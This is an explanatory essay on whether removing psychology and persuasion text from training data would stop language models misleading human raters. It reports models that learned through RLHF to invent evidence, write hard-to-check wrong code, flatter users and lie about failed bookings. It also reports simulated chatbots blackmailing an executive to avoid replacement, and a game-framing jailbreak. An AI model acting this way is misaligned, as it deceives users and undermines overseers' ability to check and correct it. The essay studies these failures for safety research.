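# Would removing knowledge of persuasion and psychology from training data stop language models exploiting their human raters?

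## What is being proposed, and what do the terms mean?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. They first train a model on an enormous quantity of human writing, then adjust it based on how people judge its answers. People can approve of an answer that only looks right, so the second stage can reward a model for misleading them. One proposed remedy is to keep text about persuasion, manipulation and human psychology out of the training data, or to erase what a finished model has learned from it, which would leave the model with less knowledge it could use to mislead people.

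### Learning from text, then from people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote, describes how developers collect and clean text from across the internet before training, often filtering out harmful content and duplicates. The proposal would extend this routine filtering to knowledge of persuasion and psychology, a much larger and vaguer target than duplicates.

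Pretraining comes next. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. This repeats for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. The model isn't told what the text is about, but some grasp of how people respond to one another helps it predict the next line of a sales letter or a quarrel between spouses, and training reinforces whatever improves prediction. A model's *persuasion knowledge* is what it has learned about the ways people influence each other, including people's biases, emotions and limits of attention.

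Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and is not much good at answering questions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence, in which developers next train the base model on curated pairs of instructions and responses, and then on human preferences. Training on human preferences is *feedback training*. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the term mostly used in the technical literature.

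A *rater*, often a paid crowd-worker, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Raters are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer that training produces, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate their choices. In the usual set-up the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

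P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores until these chances match the raters' choices. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the gap between the scores settles near 0.85, whatever their reasons. Correctness affects the scores only through the raters' choices.

The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also describes a simpler procedure, which draws N candidate answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. The selection is easier to see here. If the model uses a certain tone one time in ten, that tone will appear at least once in sixteen independent draws about 81% of the time, and if the reward model scores it above everything else, it will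 be selected whenever it appears. The proposal depends on the fact that a tone the model never uses cannot be selected.

Developers now get some feedback from other AI systems instead of people, and they can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically. The problem of models exploiting human raters applies to the part of training that still relies on human judgement, directly or through a reward model.

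### A rater with three minutes

A rater might have three minutes to check two answers about a long inquiry report on a warehouse fire. The question is why the alarm stayed silent. One answer states flatly that a wiring fault disabled the alarm, and cites testimony the inspector never gave. The other correctly says that someone probably removed the battery, but adds that the report never states this outright. The rater skims the report, can't find the passage that would settle the question, and picks the first answer because its author seems to have found it.

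The time limit and the long document come from a real experiment. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to decide between two answers to a question about a passage, with a model's choice and its argument in front of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is somewhat under 4,000 words, or roughly a quarter of an hour of ordinary reading. (These hurried judges tested the finished models. The judgements that had trained the reward models came from other people, some of them with no time limit.)

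*Rater exploitation* means gaining approval through raters' errors or limits instead of through better answers. Wen and colleagues make this precise by separating whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Many older failures involve only the score. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that did well on an automatic measure although its summaries were barely readable, and anyone who looked at them would have rejected them. In the warehouse case, a person looks at the output and still approves it.

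The definition does not require intent. The wiring-fault answer could come from a model that has learned that hurried readers trust citations. It could equally come from a model that has no knowledge of readers and adopted a tone because it scored well. The rater cannot tell these apart, and the reward model gives both the same score. Removing knowledge of psychology would clearly hamper the first model but might not hamper the second.

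It is well established that raters err in this direction. The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

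### Before training or after it

*Pretraining data filtering* removes chosen text before a model's initial training, so that the model never learns from it. In one version of the filter used in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project on hazardous biology, a list of telltale terms flags suspect documents, and a trained classifier then selects which of those to remove. Filtering can also remove individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

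Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, define the aim of *unlearning* as efficiently removing data, knowledge or behaviours from a model that has already been trained. According to *DETER* (2026), a paper on making such removals resist tampering, the methods act either on the model's outputs or on its internal representations.

Filtering is the more drastic of the two because it requires pretraining again from scratch. *Position* (2026), a paper warning that alignment researchers are building tools a censor could use, points out that only well-resourced organisations can afford this. A model cannot produce facts that were absent from its pretraining unless someone supplies them later, through further training or in the prompt, though it may still work out general patterns from the text that remains. Unlearning costs far less and works on existing models, but it is unclear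 whether it removes the knowledge or only makes it harder to reach.

Either way, someone has to decide which knowledge to remove (the *forget domain*) and which to leave intact (the *retain domain*). A textbook on cognitive bias is easy to place in the forget domain, but a novel about a confidence trickster is harder to classify.

In their usual form, both methods also act on what a model knows, which is separate from its *propensity*, or tendency to behave in a certain way. A pharmacist, for example, knows which doses are lethal but does not hand them out. Most existing work on manipulation tries to change a model's propensity without changing its knowledge.

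### Skladany's "datarails"

The fullest public statement of the proposal is *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* by the law professor Martin Skladany (2025), published in the magazine Noema on 20 November 2025. It calls for a legal ban on certain training data. Skladany starts from a simulation by Anthropic in which chatbots with access to an executive's emails learned that they would be replaced, and often threatened to expose the executive's affair. He asks what will keep such systems from using their knowledge of how humans think against us.

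Skladany proposes *datarails*, limits on what goes into a model, to complement the guardrails that limit what comes out. Guardrails can be bypassed. He describes a hacker who got bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT by proposing a game in which its safeguards did not apply. He argues that developers cannot foresee every such trick, but they can inspect a dataset before they use it. He adds that some harmful output is hard to flag because its effect builds up slowly. This second argument seems stronger for persuasion, since no single sentence has to look dangerous.

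He would exclude two fields from the training data. In behavioural economics, he lists framing (people decide differently when the same choice is presented differently), anchoring (people rely too heavily on the first piece of information they get), loss aversion (a loss weighs more than an equal gain), herd behaviour, choice overload, present bias, the endowment effect and social normalisation. In neuroscience, he would exclude everything from how regions of the brain interact to how rewards, punishments and time pressure, such as that on the rater with three minutes, affect decisions.

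For enforcement, Skladany suggests that laboratories verify and document what they left out, and disclose a random sample of their training data for inspection. Governments could try to jailbreak models (trick them past their safeguards) to see whether they reveal any knowledge of behavioural economics or neuroscience, and bounties would encourage outside hackers to do the same. He hopes for an international treaty, and expects foreign laboratories to comply with American rules to keep access to the American market. The jailbreak test would catch a model that can define anchoring, but not one that has only picked up the habit of mentioning a high price first.

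He allows exceptions for medical and public health research in limited systems, and for specialised educational tools, provided a firewall separates them from other AI programs and the internet. He calls the complaint that models cannot unlearn what they have already processed "a smoke screen", because retraining is expensive but possible. He cites China's removal of discussion of Tiananmen Square from its internet as evidence that large-scale scrubbing works. *Position* warns about this very use of such tools.

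Skladany concedes that AI might discern human weaknesses on its own by looking at how people communicate with each other. He answers that a future possibility is no excuse for inaction now. That is a fair point about political responsibility, but it doesn't show that the ban would work, and AI may already be able to infer these weaknesses from ordinary text.

Skladany's essay is about consumers and voters. It does not discuss raters or the possibility that feedback training might lead models to exploit their weaknesses. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), a review led by researchers in industry, makes the link to raters. It observes that much manipulation works without people consciously noticing it, so raters may miss it or even rate it favourably. The remedies it surveys are evaluation, prompting, classifiers, feedback training itself,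 AI assistance for raters and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). Filtering the training data is not among them, nor is it among the mitigations for manipulation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. There is an older argument in AI safety for systems that model people less, but the idea is still marginal as a remedy for persuasion.

### The argument as a chain

Applied to raters, the proposal comes down to four claims, and it needs all of them.

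1. Text about persuasion and psychology teaches a model how to influence people.
2. The model's answers exploit raters because it has that knowledge.
3. Feedback training selects those answers, since raters or the reward model score them highly.
4. Removing the text breaks the chain, at an acceptable cost.

Each claim has a weak version that is probably true and a strong version that the proposal requires. Psychology textbooks surely teach a model something about people, but filtering them out only works if they teach something that the rest of human writing does not. Knowing how readers think could surely help a model write the wiring-fault answer, but removing that knowledge only helps if the model could not have arrived at the answer without it. As for the drawbacks of filtering, a model that understood people badly would presumably also be a worse tutor, and might be worse at noticing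 that a user was in distress.

Yang and colleagues challenge even the selection step, which sounds the safest. They measured sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training. After the instruction stage, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These were small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and agreeing with a user's opinion is not the same as deceiving a rater who is trying to check a fact. The instruction data may also include answers by other models that had been through feedback training, in which case raters would still have influenced the models, but at an earlier stage. Still, the result makes the choice of training text matter more, while suggesting that the text to worry about may be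 examples of flattery rather than research on why flattery works.

### No direct test

A direct test of the proposal would be to pretrain two models on data that differ only in whether they include text on persuasion and psychology, give both models the same feedback training, and then count how often raters with limited time accept a wrong answer from each. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from work on other kinds of knowledge or misbehaviour.

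Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest in design, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without text about AI systems, then gave both groups identical instruction and preference training. Before that second stage, the filtered models chose the misaligned option in written scenarios 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered models. The experiment involved no human judges, and text about AI may affect a model's behaviour quite differently from text about people. Each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips, which a large laboratory could easily afford, so cost does not explain why nobody has tried the same with persuasion.

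In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) used unlearning to train two models to stop asserting falsehoods under pressure, such as an instruction to please the user. Deception on unseen questions fell from over 50% to under 3%, but ten further training steps on deceptive examples could restore most of it. They wanted to remove the link between the pressure and the lie, and deliberately left the models' knowledge alone because a model that misleads a user in this way already has the knowledge to answer correctly.

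## Why might a system that knows less about people be easier to judge?

The older argument for systems that model people less comes from work on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match people at most kinds of mental work. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that safety researchers should put more effort into designs without human models. A *human model* is any internal representation a system uses to predict what people will think, approve or do. Their argument starts with a person who, like a rater, has to decide whether to trust a machine's work.

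### The transit system

Kumar and Garrabrant separate what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to check whether they are getting it. Approval is one of those procedures, and people give it with limited information and time. As an example of a human model, Kumar and Garrabrant offer a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome, which is very nearly what a reward model is.

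Suppose a city wants an AI system to design its mass transit. The engineers aren't sure the system is safe, so they run it in isolation on data from an invented city, and then from more unusual ones to see whether it can handle them. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Should the city build one of them?

For Kumar and Garrabrant, whether a design that looks good is good depends a good deal on whether the system that made it models people. If it doesn't, it had no way to aim at the reviewers' approval, and the design probably looks good because it is. If it does, the design will suit both the city and the reviewers in many ways, but the reviewers are badly placed to notice where it suits them and not the city. There may well be designs with the opposite fault, which serve the city but displease the reviewers, but the reviewers turn those down.

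A very good model of people would also include the fact that they hate to be fooled, but this helps the city only if the system has learned that preference correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, the reviewers should expect to be fooled whenever a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. The same is true for the rater with three minutes and a long report on a warehouse fire, because inventing the inspector's testimony takes the system less work than finding the right passage.

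The city needs an audit that is independent of the thing it audits. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The more a system's outputs reflect the reviewers' habits of judgement, the less anyone can learn about the design from the reviewers' verdict. The two compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old exam papers. The score is still some evidence of how well the student knows the subject, but it becomes weaker evidence as it rises.

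### The audit in numbers

Kumar and Garrabrant give no figures, but Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. Let g be the share of designs that are good, a the chance that a good design looks good to the reviewers, and b the chance that a bad one does. Then

P(good, given that it looks good) = g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b)

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all designs are good, every good one looks good, and 5% of the bad ones do too. A design that looks good is then good 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025) of the time, or 95%. If the system gains some knowledge of how to please reviewers, and 40% of its bad designs now look good, that figure falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. The reviewers are as careful as before, but their approval is weaker evidence that a design is good because more of the bad designs they see look good.

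This problem gets worse as tasks get harder. If only one design in ten is good, an approved design has a 69% chance of being good in the first case and a 22% chance in the second. Most hard questions that raters face are presumably closer to this one-in-ten example, and they are also the questions on which approval matters most.

Understanding people might make a system better at designing transit, which would raise g, the share of designs that are good. A defender of human models has to claim that this gain is large enough. With 40% of bad designs looking good, g would have to rise from 50% to about 89% to get back to 95%. That isn't absurd for a task such as comforting someone, where understanding people is most of the skill, but it seems a lot to expect when the task is answering a question about a wiring fault.

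### Training against the test

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models doesn't entirely remove the problem. If the reviewers spot a flaw, the engineers will reject the design, debug the system and run it again. After enough rounds, the only flaws left may be ones the reviewers can't see, even though the system knows nothing about reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and think it is weaker than selection inside the system, which happens far more often.

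Frequency may not be the main difference, though. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott (2025) works through a case in which 90% of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model, one that doesn't do what its developers intend. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer tests each model once, at the end of training, and if it fails, discards it and starts again with another idea. Out of every hundred models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes is aligned half the time.

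Suppose the developer instead adds the test to the training objective. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to circumvent, so that every misaligned model that fails it is very similar to another misaligned model that passes. Training then only has to change a misaligned model slightly to make it pass, without making it aligned, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the arithmetic, the 10% is a judgement about how training tends to behave.

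A commenter objected that the ideas may all work or all fail together, in which case trying again would help little. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that the line between training signals and held-back tests is less clear than that, because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for good behaviour. Both points seem right, but neither makes a test reliable if the model can pass it with a small cosmetic change.

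Feedback training uses raters' approval as its training signal, so it selects for approval whatever the model has read. By contrast, the transit system that Kumar and Garrabrant trust was not trained on approval. Removing psychology from a language model's training data might reduce its head start in pleasing raters, but it would not restore the independent audit. For that, a developer would need judges whose verdicts were never used in training, and even they would share many of the raters' weaknesses.

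### From modelling people to manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main worry is bugs. They think the first very capable system will probably differ from its design in ways its builders didn't intend, so they want all the nearby designs to be safe too. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will overlook would need only a small change to use those predictions to manipulate them. In their toy example, a system's objective has the wrong sign. If the objective concerned puzzles, the system would be bad at puzzles, but if it concerned human values, the result could be catastrophic.

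Arbital, a website that collected explanations of ideas in AI alignment, describes one way to build a system without a human model, the *Behaviorist genie*. A genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and a behaviorist one models minds only in as much detail as an approved list of simple models allows. The name recalls B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of what goes on inside people's heads. Such a system might understand materials and machines extremely well and still be unable to manipulate its programmers.

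Such a system would be very hard to build, because its builders would need to reliably detect whenever it was trying to model a person, including when it was modelling something people had partly affected, such as most objects in a city. Arbital also considers having human monitors approve each new subject before the system thinks about it, but notes that a system might propose one every second.

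Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, commented on the page that the idea was too improbable to spend time on yet. He doubted that developers would accept such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine a system that was under control until it started thinking about people, and he saw such a failure as a bug that would indicate something deeply wrong. This second point applies fairly directly to raters. In feedback training, the underlying fault is that the model earns reward for approval even when the approval is mistaken. Removing knowledge of psychology would leave that fault in place, though it could still be worth doing if nobody knows how to fix the reward.

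Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. A system that proves theorems without modelling anyone may be safe, but it isn't obvious how to use theorems to bring about a better future. Tasks also reveal information about people: a transit system is built for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reflects whoever designed it. People leave things they care about out of written instructions, and a machine that fills the gaps has to guess what they meant. Systems that model people may also perform better, and if they do, developers who avoid human models will lose to those who use them. Kumar and Garrabrant present their arguments as reasons to investigate avoiding human models, not as decisive.

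### Does ignorance cost oversight?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought the alternative unpromising. He and Garrabrant debated it in February 2021, and Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then Garrabrant had a clearer idea of what he meant by "close". He mainly worried that someone looking inside a system would be unable to tell whether it was trying to manipulate its overseer or thinking about its overseer for legitimate reasons. He saw no hope of making that distinction, but guessed that with twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He therefore thought it would be easier to forbid thinking about people altogether.

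Shah's main reply was that this also gives up human oversight of the system's thinking. If people judge only results, the system may learn little about them, because whether a physics result is right doesn't depend on who checks it. If people also judge how the system reached the result, it will pick up some of the large amount of information their judgements contain about how people reason. Shah guessed that feedback on the process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten (he said he had made the number up), but add only about 1% to that in a sales or marketing system, which has to understand people anyway. Without such feedback, a system might reach its answers by reasoning that nobody understands. Garrabrant agreed that this was a risk, but a different kind of risk from manipulation.

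We can test this reply with the illustrative numbers above, in which the human model raised the share of bad designs that look good from 5% to 40%. To cancel that increase, oversight of the system's thinking would have to catch seven in eight of the bad designs that fool the reviewers. If it catches half, an approved design has an 83% chance of being good, compared with 71% without oversight and 95% without the human model. So the disagreement depends largely on how good the oversight is, and Shah said he was a lot more optimistic about that than Garrabrant. The calculation also favors oversight, because it assumes the system hasn't learned to make its thinking look good. If feedback on the thinking is part of training, MacDermott's problem applies to the thinking too.

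Shah's reply is strongest against a developer who refuses to train on human judgements of reasoning. It is weaker against one who examines a finished model's internal workings and uses the findings only to decide whether to release it, because the model learns nothing about people from that inspection. It barely applies to data filtering, because a filtered model would still learn from people's judgements of its answers, and of its reasoning if developers wanted that.

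Another of Shah's points does apply here. He thought a science system without human models was the lower-risk option while systems were only somewhat more capable than people. He was far more afraid of it with much more capable systems, because a system with goals of its own would have reasons to learn about people and could do so very quickly. Its initial ignorance would therefore give people the least protection against highly capable systems, where they would need it most.

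### How long ignorance lasts

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a much humbler system that starts out ignorant and learns. It recommends one video a day from a fresh set of 1,000, and its goal is for the user to watch to the end. Each video has five features that match or miss the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that play on irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has a matching set of ten numbers. If Δ_R is the distance between video and user on the preference features, and Δ_p the distance on the irrationality features, then

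P(user watches to the end) = e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Only the preferences affect how much the user benefits from the video. The benefit is 10 − 100Δ_R², where zero means the video is as good for the user as what they would have done instead.

A system that knows both the user's preferences and their irrationalities gets users to finish a video about 77% of the time and leaves them worse off, at around −2.4 each. An "aligned" system that always picks the video the user would most enjoy succeeds only about 46% of the time, but its users gain about +3. The other systems also try to maximize watching time but start with partial knowledge or none. Of these, the one that starts with only the user's preferences does the least harm, while the one that starts with only the irrationalities exploits those from the first day. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's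 irrationalities than their values.

That supports the proposal, up to a point. The systems that pursue watching time all learn only from whether the user finished the video, and their behaviour converges on that of the system that knew everything. The system that started out knowing only users' preferences becomes worse for them as it discovers their weaknesses, so initial ignorance delays the harm. The long-run difference between −2.4 and +3 comes from the goal, since the aligned system also has full knowledge of what its users like.

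The simulation probably exaggerates how fast a system can make up for its ignorance. Gorman and Armstrong gave even their most ignorant system the list of ten features and the formula, so it only had to estimate ten numbers. A language model would first have to discover which features of an answer sway a rater.

Gorman and Armstrong want an AI to know as much as possible about what people value and as little as possible about how they err, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant would rather a buggy system knew little about either. Gorman and Armstrong's advice would be hard to follow by filtering text, because a novel about a bad marriage, for example, contains information about both.

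### A model trained on human text

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world was much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers went on to train AIs on human text and video. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that language models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a model of people is a large part of what pretraining produces. Anthropic, where they work, says in its summary of the persona selection model that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

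Such models are also a good starting point for predicting behaviour. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, further trained on records of psychology experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), it was better than specialist cognitive models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. Its makers trained it on the sort of data that Skladany's ban on behavioural economics would exclude, so it doesn't show what a filtered model could do.

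A model might be able to infer the filtered knowledge from the data that remains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can infer a fact that no single training document states. They gave GPT-3.5 further training on the distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its food. In another task, models saw only the results of individual coin flips and could afterwards say how biased the coin was. Human biases are somewhat similar, since they show up only across many cases. But the inference was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complicated patterns. GPT-3.5 had also already read about Paris under its own name, so inferring a bias such as anchoring would be harder for a model that had never read about it. Such a model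 might still learn to act on the pattern without being able to describe it, which would be enough to exploit a rater.

Deleting a model's knowledge of people after training has a similar difficulty. In a 2021 post on *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested that methods for erasing single facts might one day ensure that a language model isn't modelling humans. A commenter replied that someone would first have to list everything the model must not know.

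Filtering can probably make a language model's picture of people cruder, but it can't prevent the model from forming one. Recent work on sycophancy gives some reason to doubt that a cruder picture is better. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompted models to state their assumptions about users, and found that "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. The models underestimated how often people wanted information. The researchers could increase or reduce sycophancy by adjusting the internal signals associated with these assumptions. The models' flattery therefore came partly from wrong assumptions about people, and a cruder picture of people might make the problem worse.

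Accurate knowledge of a user can also do harm. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) examined whether two models echoed their users' political views. Giving the models a record of past conversations made no significant difference by itself, but they echoed users more when they could accurately infer the users' views from it. Filtering pretraining data would not remove that record, because it comes from the user.

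In the transit example, suppose that filtering cuts the share of bad answers that look good from 40% to 25% (these numbers are again illustrative). If half of all answers are good, an approved answer now has an 80% chance of being good, up from 71%. But understanding people was part of the model's job, so filtering may also make its answers worse. If only 40% of them are good, the chance falls back to 73%, and there are fewer good answers to find. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that if modelling people is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and if it is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. A language model that has read novels but not psychology textbooks still models people, but not very well.

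## When models learned to mislead raters, what did they rely on?

The case for removing psychology text assumes that models mislead people by using knowledge of how people think. Researchers have recorded a few cases in which models learned to mislead, and the answers show what the models relied on. Answers that play on a reader's feelings or biases support the proposal much more than answers that succeed because nobody had time to check them.

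### Passages and programs

The main evidence from human judges comes from an experiment by Wen and colleagues. The three-minute limit in the warehouse example comes from their reading task, where models picked an answer and argued for it. In a second task, models wrote Python programs to solve puzzles like those in programming competitions. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could tell a better answer from one that only looked better. The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters.

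For the reading task they tried two reward models. One imitated people who had judged arguments about such passages. The other imitated visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a stand-in that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had usually checked a program by running two or three simple tests on it. The stand-in agreed with the evaluators almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

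The researchers then hired people to judge answers from before and after feedback training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five people from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to the reading task. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, and they had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers turned away candidates who did badly in a trial round and paid more for correct verdicts.

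After feedback training, evaluators accepted far more wrong answers, though the models had barely improved at either task. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena one. In programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. With the first reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They still put in the time, using the full three minutes on the reading answers and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original.

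These figures can be applied to the transit example. If half of all answers are right and evaluators accept every right one, feedback training with the first reward model lowers an accepted answer's chance of being right from 71% to 61%. Assuming that evaluators accept every right answer is generous to them.

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues describe training the same starting models with rewards only for correct reading answers and for programs that passed every test. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the misleading models. In the reading task, the models' arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. These models had read the same text as the misleading ones and presumably knew the same things about people, so this knowledge wasn't enough to make them mislead anyone. It may still have been necessary, but the comparison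 can't show whether it was.

### What fooled the evaluators

The researchers used evaluators' written reasons for their verdicts to work out what had changed. The models invented evidence both before and after feedback training, but the early inventions were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense, while the later ones fitted the answer. On a question about open-access journals, which are free to read, the trained model backed the wrong choice with made-up economic figures, and the evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even someone who looked them up could be misled.

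The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and its mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot.

In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first. The trained model's code also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. But the original model's program was clearly laid out, which made its error easy to find. The evaluator could not easily follow the trained model's program, so they relied on their own tests, all of which it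 passed. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Nothing here flatters the evaluator or plays on their feelings, perhaps partly because a question about a passage gives a model little to flatter anyone about. But the programming result is hard to explain by knowledge of psychology, because the reward came from a script that ran two tests. No person, and no imitation of a person, judged the programs during training, so understanding human weakness could not have raised the model's reward. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that it learned to pass simple tests, which are the kind people write.

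### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the reading result comes largely from bugs. They reran the code intending to build on the experiment, but the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so they examined the models' input.

The reward model scored the question, the two possible answers and the argument without the passage, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was real or penalise the model in training for making things up. The model in training received only the opening of the passage, because the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The critics used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it judged that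 86 to 88% of them didn't. A model in this position can only learn to sound right, because it lacks the information it needs to be right.

The critics then fixed the set-up. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had it reason before it answered. They also stated in the reward model's prompts which quotations matched the passage word for word. Feedback training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at around 50%. They no longer saw reward hacking, by which they mean a rising score alongside falling accuracy.

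This seriously but only partly undermines the reading result. Chandna and colleagues had little computing power and reran only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, without repeating the study with human evaluators. In the programming task they found a milder form of the problem, with roughly a third of task descriptions cut short. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they think this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

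Their own results also conflict with their summary, where they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passages again, accuracy fell back to nearly chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The new model or the new prompts must therefore also have made a difference, but they didn't test which.

The original researchers replied that the reward model's flaws were part of the design. A person with a few minutes can't check a long passage, so a reward model without the passage stands in for that person, and many developers cut long inputs to save computing power. They also pointed out that they never told the model to deceive anyone or tried to reward deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention that the reward model lacked the passage. A table in the appendix omits the passage from the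 reward model's inputs, but also from the language model's, so few readers would have taken it as a disclosure.

The reply is only partly convincing, because a hurried rater can still search the passage for a suspicious quotation and the reward model could not. But the evaluators were real people who also had the passage, and they accepted the answers. The critique casts doubt on how often ordinary feedback training produces such answers, but not on whether those answers can mislead people.

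The critics' comparison also makes knowledge of psychology look less important. The models learned to make things up when neither they nor their judge had access to the facts. Llama 3.1 presumably knew at least as much about people as Llama 2 did, yet it became more accurate when it could see the passage. The comparison is only suggestive because the critics changed several things at once, but it is consistent with the appendix in which the original researchers rewarded correctness.

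### Training on users' approval

Users tell a chatbot a good deal about themselves, and developers have begun to train on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as well as on the verdicts of paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this, with one language model playing the users and another, already trained to be safe, learning from their ratings. They built four kinds of conversation:

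- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- Some users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
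- Users with political questions got strong agreement with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies in the booking conversations, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

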